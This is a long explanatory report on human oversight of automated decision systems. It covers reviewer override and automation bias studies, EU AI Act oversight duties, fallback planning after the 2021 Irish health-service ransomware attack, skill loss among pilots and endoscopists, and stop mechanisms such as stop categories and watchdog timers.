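People can appeal only after a decision has affected them. Staff can prevent the harm by overriding a wrong output, if they notice the mistake in time and have the power to block it. Many laws and operators rely on this safeguard, but in tests, professionals missed many errors and also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

### Three ways to involve a person

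*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor the system and intervene in exceptions. People "over the loop" set objectives and watch overall performance, which is closer to review. An operator can also let the system settle ordinary cases alone and send only flagged cases to a person.

| Arrangement | Time | Information | Authority | Protection from blame |
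|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each output | Enough minutes per case to read the evidence | Evidence that did not come from the system | To refuse an output without a manager's consent | Managers judge the reasons given, whatever the outcome |
| A person monitors and intervenes | Longer before harm occurs than it takes to notice, decide and act | A live display, and training in how the system fails | To take over immediately | No penalty for a reasonable intervention that proves unnecessary |
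| A person handles flagged cases | Longer per case, because the easy ones are gone | The reason for the flag, and a sample of unflagged cases | To decide afresh and to change what the system flags | No responsibility for cases they never saw |

People who must approve every output tend to lack the time to check each one properly. If a system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes 833 hours, which is full-time work for more than five people. One person working 150 hours a month would have 54 seconds per case. In Durham, police officers made the final decision on whether suspects went into custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the risk scores of a tool called HART. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the operator to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

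Monitoring works only if harm develops slowly enough for people to intervene. If the waterworks' inlet valve jams shut with two metres of water in the tank and the level falls half a metre an hour, staff have four hours to act. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had to react much faster when the MCAS software unexpectedly pushed the nose down. The EDPS attributes pilots' difficulty in overriding the software partly to inadequate training and poor information about how it worked.

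When a person handles only flagged cases, the system has to recognise which cases are unusual. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it could not alert the driver, and the crash was fatal. A benefits system can flag claims where the declared income conflicts with official records, but it will miss a wrong record that looks ordinary. The reviewer should therefore also see a random sample of unflagged cases.

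The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls the person nearest the machine a *moral crumple zone*, because that person absorbs the blame when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Fear of blame also makes reviewers more likely to agree with the system, because an official who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the system, while one who wrongly overrides it has to answer alone. An operator can reduce this difference by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or override a recommendation.

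### What professionals did with good and bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to pay the professionals based on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

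Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model's recommendations strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

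The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those using the fair model showed no such preference and those using the generic model discriminated against women. The warning evidently did not make people sceptical enough to cancel the generic model's bias.

The professionals did not follow either model closely, however. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard advice from software, rather than automation bias. This reluctance probably reduced the effect of the generic model's preference for men, but it also reduced the fair model's good influence. The payments averaged only about five euros, so people may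 behave differently when their job is at stake. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

People may also accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call *selective adherence*. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. If an official and a system share a prejudice, the official will tend to approve the errors that most need catching. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, personal preferences influenced choices about as much with a model as without one, so the models did not worsen this problem, but human review did not remove it either.

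Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined the software's advice with their own judgement, some ignored the advice, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence for this, though, because people may defer to a machine without realising it.

Experiments in medicine have found much stronger deference. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

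In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support greatly improved accuracy, but incorrect recommendations made the professionals less accurate than they were without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

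Some of this research may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. The four studies in the survey that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three others with such experts found only weak evidence of it. The radiologists were also experts, so expertise does not fully prevent the bias. But they saw wrong suggestions in almost a third of the later cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

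### When oversight helped

The payroll check in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot worked because it gave staff evidence that was missing from the travel data. The German research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases.

Having reviewers decide before they see the system's advice can also help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they work this way. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer given the explanation "deposit of 900 on 3 May counted as income" could check the bank statement in a minute, but a list of weighted factors would not allow such a quick check.

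Explanations can also draw attention to a particular kind of error. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions and found that they made the decisions fairer.

More training may also reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, residents at a more advanced stage of training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. The study included only 20 residents, so the figure could easily change in a larger one.

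### When overriding adds errors

A reviewer can correct wrong recommendations but can also overturn right ones. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong ones corrects 200 errors and leaves 300. If the same reviewer also overturns 5% of the 9,500 right ones, that adds 475 errors, bringing the total to 775.

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of right ones the reviewer overturns. After review, the error rate is

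$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f,$$

which is lower than $e$ only if

$$ec > (1-e)f, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad e > \frac{f}{c+f}.$$

With $c=40\%$ and $f=5\%$, the threshold is 11.1%, so this reviewer would improve a system that is less than about 89% accurate and make a more accurate one worse. To improve the 95% accurate system in the example, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right recommendations. If the system were 99% accurate, the limit would be 0.4%.

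| Who checks the 10,000 recommendations | Wrong ones left | Right ones overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The reviewer checks all of them | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| A more cautious reviewer checks all of them and overturns only 1% of the right ones | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| The original reviewer checks only 1,000 flagged cases, which include 300 of the errors | 380 | 35 | 415 |

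Checking only flagged cases works well here because 30% of them are wrong, so an override is much more likely to be justified. It also takes a tenth of the work. But the reviewer never sees the 200 errors among the unflagged cases, and would again do more harm than good if the flags were no better than chance.

The table weights all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. If every recommendation is to suspend a payment, a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation leaves a family without money, while one who overrides a correct recommendation lets an ineligible person keep a payment for longer. The original reviewer's 200 corrections outweigh the 475 new mistakes if a wrongful suspension does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. An operator should therefore decide how harmful each kind of error is before telling staff how readily to override.

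People can also lose much of the benefit of a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial did not test override directly, because the physicians consulted the model rather than approving its answers. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a reviewer who can improve a weak system's decisions may not be able to improve those of its successor.

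### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

An operator has to estimate both $c$ and $f$ to know whether its reviewers help. The proportion of outputs they override is not enough to determine either. The original reviewer overrides 675 of the 10,000 recommendations, or 6.75%. A colleague who caught 450 wrong recommendations and overturned 225 correct ones would have the same override rate but leave only 275 errors. Agreement rates have the same drawback. The parole experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a mistake.

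The operator can estimate how often a reviewer overturns wrong and right recommendations by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones. If it plants 100 wrong recommendations and 200 right ones, and the reviewer overturns 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, the estimated rates are 40% and 5%. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be about 30% to 50% and about 3% to 9%. The operator should plant more right recommendations in particular, because they outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in real work, so a small change in $f$, the rate at which the reviewer overturns them, has a large effect.

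Planted cases must look real but never trigger an actual payment or penalty. Pairs of cases that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality would help reveal selective adherence. Wrong cases should be fairly rare, since reviewers who expect one in three will probably look harder than usual. Afterwards, the operator can show reviewers which cases they got wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they received no such feedback, and they also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

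### Laws that require a human overseer

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight most of these policies call for. Such a requirement may do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the damage it causes.

Green instead proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

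The experiments support Green's suspicion of untested oversight better than they support a general claim that people cannot oversee software. HMRC could have passed the evidence test with its original payroll check, but not with the later version, which came after payments had stopped. The proposal's main weakness is that it applies only before adoption. To cover systems already in use, legislators would have to extend it to contract renewals or expiry dates.

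The EU's AI Act takes a more conventional approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

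These provisions cover information and authority well but do not expressly mention time or protection from blame, although "support" could include both. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals explicitly warned about a discriminatory model still followed it as often as others followed the fair one, which casts doubt on awareness as a safeguard. An operator could satisfy the wording of Article 14 without finding out how many errors its staff catch.

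For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, the operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently catches 40% of false matches, 36% will get past both, compared with 60% for one person. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they will reject almost 10%. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because two people comparing the same similar faces may well make the same mistake. The rule can be waived for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

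None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendment also leaves machinery to separate rules under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

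These duties apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting Article 14. This exemption gives the bank a reason not to improve the system, so the law adds to the technical and commercial causes of entrenchment.

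### Whether officials must know how reliable the system is

A decision can fall outside the UK's data protection safeguards because a person was involved in making it. Huq argues that an older rule of English public law can partly make up for this by requiring officials to find out whether the AI system they consult gives good advice.

The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The Secretary of State thought there was too little time to do this, particularly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

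Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The Secretary of State had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

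Huq applies this duty to officials who rely on software. An official may know every fact about a claimant and still not know whether the software's recommendation deserves any weight. Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry has to cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and that it should go further the more the official relies on the system.

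The courts set a low standard for such inquiries. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that the public authority mainly decides how far to inquire, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the same test can require more of an authority that relies heavily on a system, because information about the system's reliability is then central to a rational decision. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Balajigari* (2019) gives this some support, since it held that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

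Huq's argument reasonably extends the case law, but courts applying it would catch only the worst failures. An authority that had read a supplier's accuracy report might well satisfy the court, even if the supplier had tested the system on different kinds of cases. A more useful inquiry would establish how often the system is wrong in cases like the one at hand, and how often the authority's own staff notice. An official who knows only that the system sometimes makes mistakes is much like the Secretary of State, who knew that the teachers might refuse to help but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

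## Keeping the ability to work without the system

An override changes one output, but switching a system off stops all of its work at once. A stop mechanism is therefore of little use if nobody can take over that work. The operator then has to either leave a faulty system running or cause a different kind of harm by switching it off. To avoid this, the operator has to decide in advance which work must continue, and keep the staff, records and equipment to do it.

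### Ireland's hospitals in 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted files across the computers of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and demanded a ransom. The HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, this cut off the attackers' access. Many of these systems stored information rather than making decisions, but the outage shows what a large organisation can do without its computers.

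Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, medical imaging, payroll, email and networked phones. Radiotherapy stopped at five HSE centres, and more than half of the country's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments. Community staff could not look up their patients' appointments, treatment plans or contact details. Staff kept treating patients, using pen and paper and communicating by mobile phone, analogue phone, fax and face-to-face meetings.

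Arguably, the services that still kept patient records on paper coped best. PwC recommended building resilience into the digital systems that replace paper, and did not conclude that hospitals should keep using it.

The HSE had restored about half of its applications after a month and 1,075 of 1,087 after four months. The attackers released a decryption key after six days. Without it, the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data and taken much longer to recover, because it had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

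The HSE had no ranked list of clinical systems, so its technicians could not restore the most important ones first. Its emergency plans covered bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, all of which bring in more patients, but relied on the infrastructure continuing to work. The paper records also created more work, because many patients had received temporary record numbers that staff were still matching to the permanent records when the review came out in December.

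### Deciding what has to continue

PwC advises all organisations to plan for losing their IT completely for up to several weeks. An operator can start by asking how long each function can stop before it causes serious harm, and then set a minimum service for each. For an imaginary benefits agency, the result might look like this:

| Function | Longest acceptable interruption | Minimum service | What takes over |
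|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments | A few hours | A fixed sum for anyone without money for food | Staff with paper forms and authority to pay |
| Regular payments | One day | Last month's amount for every current claimant | A saved payment file that the bank has agreed to accept |
| New claims | Two weeks | Decisions for people with no other income | Trained staff working from documents |
| Checks for past overpayments | Three months | None | Nothing |

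The last row frees staff for the other three. HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries belonged in a row like this.

Staff also need records they can read when the system is off. The benefits agency needs a recent list of claimants with their contact details, payment amounts and undecided claims, held securely on paper or on a separate computer. The plan and the phone numbers of the people who carry it out must also be available outside the network, in case it fails. The HSE lost its email just when it needed to coordinate thousands of people. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about much larger disasters, noting that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery.

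### How a backlog grows and clears

An outage can keep delaying people long after the system is restored. If an agency receives 10,000 cases a week and its staff can handle 2,500 without the system, the backlog grows by 7,500 a week and reaches 30,000 after a four-week outage. If the restored system can handle 12,000 cases a week while 10,000 new ones keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a week and takes 15 weeks to clear.

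In general, if $A$ cases arrive each week, the fallback handles $F$, the restored system clears $C$, and the stop lasts $T$ weeks, the recovery time in weeks is

$$R = \frac{T(A-F)}{C-A}.$$

More fallback capacity shortens the recovery, and it helps much more if the fallback staff keep working after the system returns:

| Cases the fallback handles each week | Cases waiting after four weeks | Recovery if fallback staff return to other work | Recovery if they keep going |
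|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2,500 | 30,000 | 15 weeks | 6.7 weeks |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 10 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| 7,500 | 10,000 | 5 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

The system's spare capacity, $C-A$, matters just as much. If the restored system could clear only 10,500 cases a week, clearing the same 30,000 would take 60 weeks. An operator that buys just enough capacity for normal work will never catch up unless people help or fewer cases arrive.

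Entering the manual cases into the restored system can cancel part of the gain. Staff handle 10,000 cases by hand over the four weeks. If entering each one takes as much of the system's capacity as a new case, recovery takes 20 weeks instead of 15, the same as with no fallback. The fallback is still worthwhile because those 10,000 people get their decisions on time, but the plan should include staff for data entry.

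Ranking cases by urgency can protect the people least able to wait. If 2,000 of each week's cases are urgent and staff can handle 2,500 cases a week, they can handle all the urgent ones by taking them first. If they work in order of arrival instead, someone with an urgent case could wait three weeks.

### Whether people can still do the work

These calculations assume that staff can do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation erodes this ability. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over in those conditions tends to require more skill than normal operation. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced worker who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner.

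Bainbridge distinguished manual skills from the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. The first people to supervise an automated plant may manage because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will not have had that experience.

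### What happened to pilots' skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were generally still good at reading the instruments and handling the controls, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer switched off. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abort the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

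The pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does, but inattentive pilots might make more errors anyway. The experiment had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) was less reassuring about handling skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while *Flying the Needles* scored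 how closely pilots followed the approach path. Long-haul pilots also use automation heavily, so *Flying the Needles* cannot fully separate its effect from that of flying less often.

Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its crew suddenly had to take over from the automatic flight system. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes how the system handed control to the crew shortly after detecting faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The engines and flight controls still worked, but the crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later. The accident report listed the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

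Casner and colleagues simulated a similar fault by making every airspeed display wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them triggered the warning at least four times. The researchers had disabled the alerts that normally identify such faults, so the test was harder than many real failures. Even so, noticing that something is wrong is not enough to make a person a good fallback.

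### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on only some days. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

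The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and a heavier workload or different patients could have affected the results. Detection in the AI-assisted examinations was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. If AI improves detection, as many randomised trials have found, the lower rate with AI suggests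 that something else may have changed too. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that medical AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance. A later trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

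| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and several of them did few examinations in the last period.

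Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this finding a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Polish study measured performance while endoscopists still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after researchers had taken the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If they are right, permanently retiring a system may do little lasting damage to performance, but the first days of a sudden outage could still be difficult because staff are used to having help.

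Pilots' difficulties with navigation and diagnosis are therefore a stronger reason to plan for skill loss than the Polish result. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, warns that organisations often expect human abilities to return on their own once a system is gone, although skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence. An operator should measure how well its own staff work without the system rather than assume that their skills have declined or will recover.

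### Practice and drills

Bainbridge proposed that people control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly recommends considering a minimum amount of practice for doctors without AI. It cites the UK's diabetic eye screening programme as a rare service that regularly tests its human graders.

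A benefits agency could give each trained official ten ordinary cases a month to decide without the system, then compare their decisions with the correct ones. This shows how many cases an official can handle in a day and how many errors to expect, which the agency needs to estimate $F$ in the backlog formula. An estimate based on how fast staff worked before automation is likely to be too optimistic.

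Individual practice does not test whether the whole fallback works. To test that, the agency needs a drill in which a team works for a day with only the saved records, paper forms and separate phones, while the real system keeps running in case the drill fails. The team should also practise the restart by entering its paper decisions and checking for duplicate payments. Drills also have to vary. In the simulator study, pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

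### Getting the data out of the supplier's system

A supplier can go bankrupt, withdraw its product or fall out with the operator. Trained staff cannot do much if the supplier then holds the only usable copy of the records. The operator should negotiate its exit terms before it signs the contract and becomes locked in. The contract should give it:

- a complete copy of its data, decision rules and logs at regular intervals, in a documented format that other software can read;
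- the right to keep using the last working version for a fixed period at the existing price;
- help from the supplier's technical staff during the move, at a price agreed in advance;
- a ban on deleting anything until the operator has loaded its copy and checked it.

A bankrupt supplier may be unable to keep these promises, so regular copies protect the operator better than a right to request one when the contract ends. An independent third party can also hold the program's source code and release it if the supplier fails, but the operator would still need programmers who understand it.

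The agency has to test its backups, for example by loading the latest one onto a separate computer and asking an official to find the address, last payment and unfinished claims of 20 people. PwC recommends keeping backups offline and checking that all systems can return to the same point in time. If the restored payment records date from Friday and the claim records from Monday, staff may pay people whose claims ended over the weekend.

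### Who pays for capacity that usually sits idle

If one official can handle 50 cases a week by hand, raising the fallback from 2,500 cases a week to 5,000 takes 50 more people, who would cost £2 million a year at £40,000 each. In a four-week stop, they would cut the total delay from 285,000 case-weeks to 140,000, where a case-week is one case delayed by one week. If each case-week costs the person affected £20, the extra staff would save those people £2.9 million per stop. Keeping the staff idle between stops pays only if a stop occurs at least once every 17 months or so.

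Few agencies would expect such frequent stops, but the 50 people do not have to be idle between them. They could spend most of the year on work that can wait for a month, such as checking samples of automated decisions or deciding appeals, which would also keep them in practice at deciding cases. Training them for two weeks a year would cost about £77,000 in salaries, which would pay for itself even if a stop occurred only once in 30 years.

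Even a cheap fallback may go unfunded, because claimants bear most of the harm from delay. The HSE's IT budget for 2021 was about €202 million, less than 1% of its total budget, and many people told PwC they were frustrated that money went to new projects and features while the underlying technology lacked maintenance. A regulator or funding ministry can correct this by requiring a tested fallback as a condition of running the system and funding that fallback as part of the system's cost.

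Several agencies could share a pool of trained staff to save money. This works if their systems fail at different times, but not if they all depend on the same network or supplier.

### When another machine is the better fallback

People are a poor fallback when the work is too fast for them. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In the water tank, a mechanical float valve could shut off the inflow at a set water level even if the computer and its power supply had failed.

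Some work is also too large for people to do by hand. No practical number of staff could calculate Child Benefit for millions of families, but a small program could repeat last month's payments. It would overpay some people whose circumstances had changed and miss new claimants, so staff would have to handle new claims and urgent changes. Repeating the payments for a month would probably do far less harm than paying nobody.

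The second system must not fail for the same reason as the first. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a network failure, both will be down about 0.11% of the time. Two programs from different suppliers may still share a data centre, a database or a mistaken reading of the law.

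When an operator stops a system because its rule is unlawful, a backup that applies the same rule is useless. People are then the better fallback, provided they have the authority to decide differently and enough recent practice to do it well. Many operators will need both a simple program for routine cases and trained staff for unusual ones.

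## Building and testing a stop mechanism

An operator with a tested fallback can tolerate switching its system off, but it still needs a mechanism that does so reliably. Before building one, the operator has to decide what state the stop should produce.

### Choosing a safe state

Cutting the power makes a saw safe once the blade stops turning, but it could kill a patient on a ventilator, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The UK Government's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* allow for such differences. A stop control must bring equipment to "a safe condition in a safe manner", but it does not have to halt the equipment completely or cut off its energy unless health and safety requires this.

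To find the safe state, the operator can ask what would happen to each thing the system controls in the first minute, hour and day after a stop.

| What the system does | If someone simply switches it off | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Drives a saw | The blade coasts to a halt | Power off and blade braked |
| Ventilates a patient | The patient may stop breathing | A simpler ventilator, or a nurse with a hand-squeezed bag |
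| Pays benefits | Nobody receives any money | Last month's payments repeated |
| Suspends benefits | Payments continue | No new suspensions |
| Trades shares | Orders stay open in the market | Orders cancelled, and a trader in charge of the shares already bought |

An agency that both pays and suspends benefits therefore needs two separate stops, because one switch for everything would leave families without money.

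Some safe states last only a few hours. If the waterworks stops its controller with the inlet valve closed, the tank cannot overflow, but it holds only about four hours' supply, as with the jammed valve described earlier. Leaving the valve open keeps the supply going but eventually floods whatever lies below the tank. If there are houses below, closing the valve is probably the better choice, provided someone can get there and operate the valve by hand within four hours.

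Specialists can disagree about the safe state even for a common machine. The UK's Health and Safety Executive told makers of mobile work platforms, which lift people to work at height, that the emergency stop must not disable safety functions such as overload and tilt monitoring. International Rental News' *HSE retracts emergency stop statement* (2025) reports that the regulator withdrew the statement after industry associations objected that it did not reflect common practice.

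### Three ways to stop a machine

*Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises the three categories of stop defined in the international standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

If a robot arm needs power to grip a sheet of glass, a category 0 stop will make it drop the glass. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the arm keeps its grip but can move again. For this reason, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to monitor and maintain this kind of stop. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. Removing power may not be enough, because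 equipment can also store energy, for example as compressed air. STFC, a UK research council, advises that the stop control should cut off or release this energy if it could be dangerous.

Office systems have rough equivalents:

| Category | Machine | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power | Shut down the servers at once, perhaps with half of tonight's payments sent |
| 1 | Brake, then cut the power | Finish the current payment file, accept no more work, then shut down |
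| 2 | Brake and keep the power on | Make no new decisions, but let staff read the records |

Category 2 is usually the most useful here because the fallback staff need the records. In 2021, Ireland's health service had good reason to choose something closer to category 0, because the attackers gained more access the longer its network stayed up.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer counts down from, say, two seconds, and the control program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, it misses the reset and the timer triggers the stop, without anyone having to notice or understand the fault.

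The Machinery Regulation applies the same principle to remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Self-driving machinery that needs a remote supervisor may not operate while the supervision link is inactive. Scheduled expiry works like a watchdog timer set to a year instead of two seconds, halting the system unless somebody reviews it.

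A watchdog timer detects a program that has frozen, but not one that is running normally and doing the wrong thing, because that program still resets the timer on time. Detecting that fault requires checking the program's outputs.

### A simple controller that takes over

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a complex controller while it runs and hands control to a simpler one when danger is near. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main controller is highly optimised for a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

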